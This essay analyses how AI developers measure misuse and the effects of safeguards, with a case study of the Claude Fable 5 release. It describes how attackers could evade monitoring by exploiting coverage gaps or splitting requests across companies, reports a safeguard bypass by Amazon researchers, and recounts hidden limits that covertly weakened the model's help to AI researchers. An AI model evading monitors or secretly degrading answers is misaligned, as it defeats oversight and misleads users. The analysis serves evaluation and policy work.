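Threat reports give much more detail about individual attackers but aren't meant to measure misuse. Anthropic says that the cases in its September 2026 report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found. They cover seven kinds of harm, from cyberattacks and fraud to weapons development. Only one involved a Fable or Mythos model, a case of illicit distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers. Anthropic credits those models' safeguards with greatly reducing their ability to do harmful cyber tasks. That may be right, but there could be other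 reasons why so few cases involved these models. Attackers may have preferred the less protected models or escaped detection, and Fable 5 was publicly available for less than three of the nine months the report covers.

OpenAI's figures on violence are similarly hard to interpret. The company made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, but Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that it didn't say how this compared with earlier quarters, how many users or conversations the referrals came from, or how many led to arrests. OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months from early 2027, with data on how well its safeguards work, but hasn't said which measures it will include. A prevalence estimate and a detection rate would be far more useful than more totals.

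Developers also monitor for misalignment, where a model pursues something its developer didn't intend. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes four automated layers. The first uses probes to look for warning signs in the model's internal activity. The next three are a review by another model, an investigation by an AI agent and a further automated investigation. People respond to what the system finds. Layers like these can reduce false alarms in the same way as the second check in the example above.

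OpenAI evaluates its monitoring system with recorded incidents, simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic and red-teaming. The simulated attacks work like planted cases, and audits can find problems that the monitors missed. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that outside testers still found gaps in the coverage of OpenAI's internal monitoring. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) discusses the limits of monitoring, fixed tests and adversarial audits.

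Coverage figures can mislead even when they are accurate. OpenAI said its monitoring of internal coding agents left less than 0.1% of traffic uncovered, mainly in custom or local setups, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. If a system had 10 million sessions, 1,000 of them harmful, an uncovered 0.1% would be 10,000 sessions, enough to contain every harmful one. This is unlikely if the gaps are random, but quite possible if someone who wants to avoid the monitor can find them.

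Users' reactions can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a method in which reasoning models use people's responses to work out whether the AI did something wrong. This method is much better at finding accidents than misuse, because a programmer whose files have vanished will probably complain, while a fraudster who gets a convincing fake invoice has no reason to.

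### What a developer's records leave out

All these methods measure misuse only where the developer can observe it. The developer can't see what people do with downloaded models, and it normally can't see what they do on a competitor's service. Suppose AI is used in 1,000 cases of some crime, with 400 involving the developer's model, 350 involving other companies' services and 250 involving downloaded models. Even a perfect estimate of misuse on the developer's own model would leave out 600 cases.

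Monitoring can also miss attackers who use several companies' models at once, because each company sees only part of the project. If every company investigates an account after six suspicious requests, an attacker who needs to make twelve can avoid investigation by sending four to each of three companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that attackers typically combine AI with older tools such as websites and social media accounts, so even the three companies together might see only a small part of the operation.

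The harm may also occur outside the monitored platform. In October 2026, OpenAI banned accounts from a Russian influence operation that ran a fake research centre in Latin America. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them using its models to create the campaign's content. A classifier that detected only propaganda could have missed them. The reports were useful evidence about the rest of the operation, though the operators had a reason to exaggerate their success to their superior.

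In another Russian case, AI-written social media posts led investigators to a much larger operation, which included a website full of copied academic work and an index that made Russia look good. But OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) acknowledges that the campaign seems to have reached fairly small audiences. So neither the number of harmful requests nor the size of the operation behind them reliably indicates how much damage was done.

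### Sharing data between companies and governments

Companies could fill some of these gaps by pooling their records. Anthropic already shares intelligence from its cases with authorities and industry partners when it considers this appropriate, and OpenAI informed the authorities about the October influence operations. Regularly matching the companies' full records would help to show how many banned attackers had moved to another company's model, and could uncover projects that attackers had split between different companies' models.

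The privacy objection is strongest for lists of people. If companies shared every flag from the monitor that is right 8% of the time, about 10,000 innocent sessions a month could count against users at every participating company. Even a list of confirmed cases might include customers whose API keys were stolen. Companies would have to limit sharing to cases that a person had checked, delete old entries, and give people a way to appeal. Cryptography can help with measurement by letting two companies count the entries their lists have in common without showing each other the lists. This works only if attackers use the same phone number, payment card or other identifier with both companies.

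Governments can do more with the data, but also more damage. Rijo recounts the case of a Brazilian farmer accused of using ChatGPT to discuss plans to kill his son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's justice ministry. The farmer spent 54 days in custody before being released with an electronic bracelet. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI handed over only the farmer's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. The referral may have saved a child's life if the accusation is true, but if it is false, the missing replies could have been important to the farmer's defence. Referrals in emergencies are easier to justify than continuous government access to conversations, which would expose many more people and might drive dissidents as well as criminals to unmonitored models.

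Companies also have commercial reasons to withhold data. Detailed records could reveal who their customers are, and information about a monitor could help attackers if it leaked. Publishing raw counts can also make a company look worse for detecting more of its misuse. Suppose company A detects 80% of the misuse on its model and reports 400 cases, while company B detects 10% and reports 100. A looks four times as bad, although it has about 500 cases and B has about 1,000. An outside auditor could plant the same test cases at both companies and publish an estimate of each company's total cases, with a margin of error. This would require no customer names, and neither company could improve its figures by searching less thoroughly.

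Sharing technical details, such as attackers' internet addresses or a description of a new jailbreak, is easier to justify because it exposes few innocent people. It helps other companies block known attacks, but it can't show how many attackers moved to another service or gave up. Measuring that requires matching records across companies, and a small study of confirmed cases under an independent auditor would be a safer way to start than a permanent shared database.

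## One release in detail: Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, took it offline on 12 June after an order from the US government, and brought it back on 1 July. In August it loosened some of the model's safeguards. Within about two months, Anthropic, its users, outside testers and the government had all reacted to those safeguards, and most left some record of what they did.

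### An early launch with a wide margin

Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave to vetted partners with its cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Fable 5 uses classifiers to detect requests about hacking, biology, chemistry or distillation. When a classifier flags a request in Anthropic's own apps, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user gets a notice.

The classifiers also block many requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this range of requests the safety margin and says it was much larger than in any earlier launch. The margin makes harmful requests less likely to get through. It also makes small jailbreaks less useful, because an attacker who barely gets past a classifier may only get answers to the harmless requests in the margin.

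The launch evidence was good but came from short tests. Participants in a bug bounty spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. An outside partner sent single harmful requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 public jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of them. But the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing, so an attacker with more time might have got further. A later random search by FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak.

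Anthropic was unusually open about how the safeguards affected its release date. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that waiting for more precise safeguards would have delayed general access by weeks or months. How much the earlier release offset the safeguards' benefit depends partly on how much misuse got through during that extra time. Anthropic required all traffic on the model to be retained for 30 days, so it could have estimated this misuse from a random sample, but it hasn't published an estimate.

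### How often the safeguards got in the way

Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards fired in fewer than 5% of sessions. Outside testers saw much higher rates. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* collects several of their results, including those from the testing firms Artificial Analysis and Vals AI and from Agents' Last Exam, a set of long tasks for AI agents. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small launch-week test by seconds0.pages.dev, put 120 harmless exam questions to the model.

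| Sample | Share blocked or sent to Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's early user sessions | Under 5% |
| Artificial Analysis's general index | About 8% |
| Agents' Last Exam | About 35% |
| 120 harmless exam questions | 36% |
| Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% |

These figures can all be right, because the samples contain different amounts of biology. In the small test, the classifier blocked all 15 high-school biology questions, including one about natural selection in giraffes, but none of the 45 on mathematics, philosophy and econometrics. It blocked only 11 of 15 on virology, where blocking was most justified. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions. If 4% of sessions concern biology and a classifier blocks every one of them, it blocks only 4% of sessions overall but makes the model unusable for teaching biology.

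The 5% may also make the classifier look better than it is, since people who leave after a few fallbacks are no longer counted. Anthropic could have measured this user response by tracking new customers who hit a fallback in their first week and comparing them with customers who did similar work but happened not to hit one.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a set of abstract reasoning puzzles, also reacted to the retention rule. It declined to run its verified tests because the rule would have put its secret questions on Anthropic's servers. So a measure that helps Anthropic find jailbreaks also deprived the public of some independent evidence about the model. Scores depended heavily on how testers treated refusals. On one set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 got 93% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 refused, and 56% when Vals AI counted refusals as failures.

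### The limits that users couldn't see

One safeguard operated without users being notified. According to the system card, the safety document released with the model, Fable 5 would give weaker help to people working on frontier AI development. Willison (2026) quotes the methods, which included altering the user's prompt and steering the model's internal activity. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

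The protests began within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the open-model researcher Nathan Lambert called it appalling to lose access without being told. Jeremy Howard of Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for its own AI research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy supported the accusation that AI safety is an excuse for monopoly. By the next day Anthropic had apologised and promised to make the limits visible.

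Anthropic's reason for hiding the limits was that attackers can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, relays the company's explanation that hidden limits let it ship quickly with very few false positives. He welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals altogether.

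The argument about probing is right that attackers do better with feedback, but it leaves out how honest users respond to a safeguard they can't see. Users who see a refusal can switch to another model, but they may build on an answer that was weakened without their knowledge. Anyone who does similar work also has a reason to distrust good answers. The limits affected 0.03% of traffic, but far more users couldn't be sure their own answers hadn't been weakened.

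Anthropic could have compared flagged accounts before and after the change, counting how many users reworded a request, gave up or left. A rise in rewording would have supported its original worry. But the comparison would have been rough, because the protests came in the same week and Anthropic warned that the visible version might produce more false positives.

### Amazon's bypass and the government's order

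Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. After learning of their report, the government ordered Anthropic on 12 June to suspend access for all foreign nationals. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the order the first known use of US export controls of this kind. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone.

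Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the bypass narrow and said the order's standard would halt nearly all new releases if the government applied it to the whole industry. According to Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same demonstration, so by Anthropic's account the bypass added nothing compared with the next-best model.

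That is strong evidence about the outputs in the report and weaker evidence about the technique. Suppose the report contained five flaws and a rival model found all five. If those five were a random sample of what the bypass could expose, the rival might still miss as many as 45% of the rest, at 95% confidence. Anthropic had also described the flaws in the demonstration as minor and previously known. A model may recognise a known flaw from its training data, so finding one is weak evidence that it could find a new one. Anthropic also had an interest in the conclusion, because it wanted its product back. A better test would have used the bypass on a few hundred programs with unpublished flaws and given each rival model the same code and budget.

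The government had a case for acting before anyone could run such a test. Officials who learn of one bypass can't tell at once whether it gives access to much more, and they can reverse a suspension more easily than a large cyberattack. But the order also took Mythos 5 away from defenders among Anthropic's vetted partners, and only a set of US organisations had it back by the end of June. Judging the order would require knowing how many people had used the bypass between 9 and 12 June and how much defensive work stopped. The retained traffic might have shown the first figure, but neither is public.

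The reaction spread to OpenAI, which had nothing to do with the bypass, so a study of Fable 5 alone would miss this effect. OpenAI agreed later that month to a staggered release of GPT-5.6, which the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* links to similar official worries about cybersecurity.

### What the new classifier bought

Anthropic trained a classifier on the reported technique. The classifier blocks it in over 99% of cases, but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic says that government testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. The Center for AI Safety adds that, according to a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Anthropic had reportedly agreed to look for security risks proactively and to tell the government about malicious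 activity.

Even against that one technique, the benefit may be small. When the new classifier flags a request, the request goes to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic had found could produce the same outputs. Unless Opus 4.8 has its own safeguard against such a request, the user gets much the same answer. The classifier can prevent harm only where the technique would have brought out something that Fable 5 can do and Opus 4.8 can't. According to Anthropic, nobody had shown that the technique did this. The classifier's false positives, meanwhile, affect programmers every day.

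It may still have been the right trade, since the alternative was probably a longer suspension. So the classifier was a response to the government at least as much as to attackers. Its effect on attackers is unknown, because the announcement doesn't include effort curves from before and after the change.

### Scoring a jailbreak by what it adds

Part of the trouble in June was that there was no agreed way to say how bad a jailbreak was. On 30 June Anthropic proposed a draft scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale rates a jailbreak by capability gain, breadth across kinds of attack, ease of weaponization and discoverability.

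The scores add up to a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, meaning the jailbreak takes attackers no further than the tools they already have, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad, easy or famous it is. Amazon's bypass would be CJS-0 if Anthropic's comparison with other models is right. Anthropic has an obvious interest in such a rule, having just lost its best product for 19 days, which is a reason to have someone else do the scoring.

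Anthropic illustrates the moving baseline with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had let a model find Log4Shell before anyone else could, that jailbreak would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

In that example the world became safer, because defenders can now find and fix the flaw. The baseline can also move for a worse reason. Suppose a jailbroken model can write a new kind of attack that no other tool can, and a month later a rival releases a downloadable model that writes it on request. The jailbreak's capability gain falls to zero, although more people can now carry out the attack. The score correctly shows that the first developer would achieve little by fixing its jailbreak, but it doesn't measure danger.

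Anthropic also uses this baseline to help decide what Fable 5 blocks. It aims to stop the model from finding flaws that other widely available models can't find, and it treats flaws those models can find as low-risk. This helps defenders, who can use Fable 5 to fix flaws that attackers could find anyway. But the rule can drift, like other standards based on rivals' models.

### Where did the users go?

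For 19 days, nobody could use Fable 5 for any purpose, which makes the suspension a rare natural experiment on displacement. No published study appears to have followed the same people across different companies' models, but three datasets each show part of what happened.

In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) tracked 297 programmers who had used Fable 5 in its first three days. The data came from labels that Anthropic's coding tool can leave on proposed code changes. Among changes with a Claude label, the share naming Fable 5 fell from 82.3% to 0.9% during the suspension, when 74.6% named Opus 4.8. After Fable 5 returned, its share was 26.9%. One programmer's labels omit the model's name, and excluding them raises the last figure to about 37%.

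Hua found little sign that programmers got more work done with the better model. The share of changes accepted within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable 5 was available, with a margin of error from −1.4 to +4.3. The programmers had approved nearly all of their own changes, so this measure could easily miss a difference in quality. Still, the weaker model seems to have been good enough for most of their work. Opus 4.8 would be less useful to an attacker who needs Fable 5's rarest abilities, but the classifiers were already meant to block those abilities.

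The labels can't show who moved to another company. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026) looked for such moves in traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to hundreds of models. Anthropic's share fell from 20.7% in launch week to 17.6% in the last full week of June, while the share of GLM, a family of Chinese models, rose from zero to 6.7%. The analysis concludes that GLM gained most of the share Anthropic lost.

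There are several problems with this. Launch week was a high point for Anthropic, whose share had been 19.1% the week before, so the loss from its normal level was about half as large. Its total traffic was higher in late June than before the launch. The daily figures in the same analysis also imply that GLM had a share of about 1.3% in launch week, not zero. The main problem is that a new model, GLM-5.2, came out on 16 June. In the three days between the suspension and that release, GLM's traffic was below its usual level. Two of those days were a weekend, but a rush of Fable users switching to GLM should have been visible by Monday. The new model probably brought GLM more traffic than the suspension did.

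Payment data show no large loss of business customers. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) found that 42.4% of US businesses in its data paid Anthropic in June, up 1.4 points, while OpenAI's share barely changed. But a firm that shifted half its work elsewhere would still count as a customer. *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users* (2026) reports that the restriction hurt Anthropic's revenue growth in June, and that growth then recovered.

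A service like OpenRouter could do much better with the records it already has. It could match accounts that used Fable 5 before 12 June with accounts that had similar habits but never tried it, then compare the share of each group's traffic that went to other companies from late May to mid-July. Suppose that share rises from 30% to 45% among the Fable 5 users and from 30% to 39% in the comparison group. The suspension then explains 6 of the 15 points, and the other 9 come from things that affected both groups. If the gap closes after 1 July, the Fable 5 users switched only while the model was suspended.

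The comparison fails if something else affected Fable users in particular. GLM-5.2 is an obvious candidate, because people who rush to try one new coding model are likely to try the next. The return is even harder to interpret than the departure. Until 7 July, many subscribers could spend only half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5, and after that they had to buy credits. The new classifier also interrupted more of their work, and GPT-5.6 reached the public on 9 July. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* found that Fable 5 made up just 6% of the tokens (units of text) that businesses bought from Anthropic in its first month back, and attributed this to the price. Users had also had only three days with the model before it was withdrawn, so withdrawing one that people had relied on for a year might lead far more of them to leave.

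None of this evidence tracks attackers. Other developers could have checked whether blocked hacking requests rose on their own models from 13 June, before GLM-5.2 made any change harder to interpret. They might have seen little change even if attackers switch models readily, because people whom Fable 5 had been refusing all week lost nothing when it went offline.

### Loosening the biology safeguards

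Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked. On 7 August, Anthropic replaced the biology classifier with a more precise one. To build it, staff rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained it. In Anthropic's tests, the change cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. People can now ask about lab results, symptoms and coursework with far fewer interruptions. Professional biologists gained much less, because virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger the fallback, which had moved to the newer Opus 5 by the time of the change.

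Anthropic made this change in response to its users, which shows that a safety margin need not be permanent. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier would still generally fire on harmful and dual-use research, but the announcement gives no figure for the harmful requests it misses. A classifier can cut fallbacks by 85% by getting better at distinguishing harmless requests from harmful ones, or by letting more of both through. To show which happened, Anthropic would have to run the same disguised harmful requests, including new ones from red-teamers, through both versions and publish both block rates.

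The 85% reduction in fallbacks may also differ in use. Students and doctors who had given up on Fable 5 have a reason to come back, and if biology questions rose more than 6.7-fold, total fallbacks would increase. That would be a good outcome, since most of the new questions would get answers. People with worse aims also have a reason to return, because the classifier now allows more ordinary medical questions that they can imitate. Anthropic could have kept the old classifier for a random tenth of accounts for a few weeks. Comparing the groups would have shown how many more biology questions people asked with the new classifier, and how many of the extra questions a reviewer would have wanted to block.
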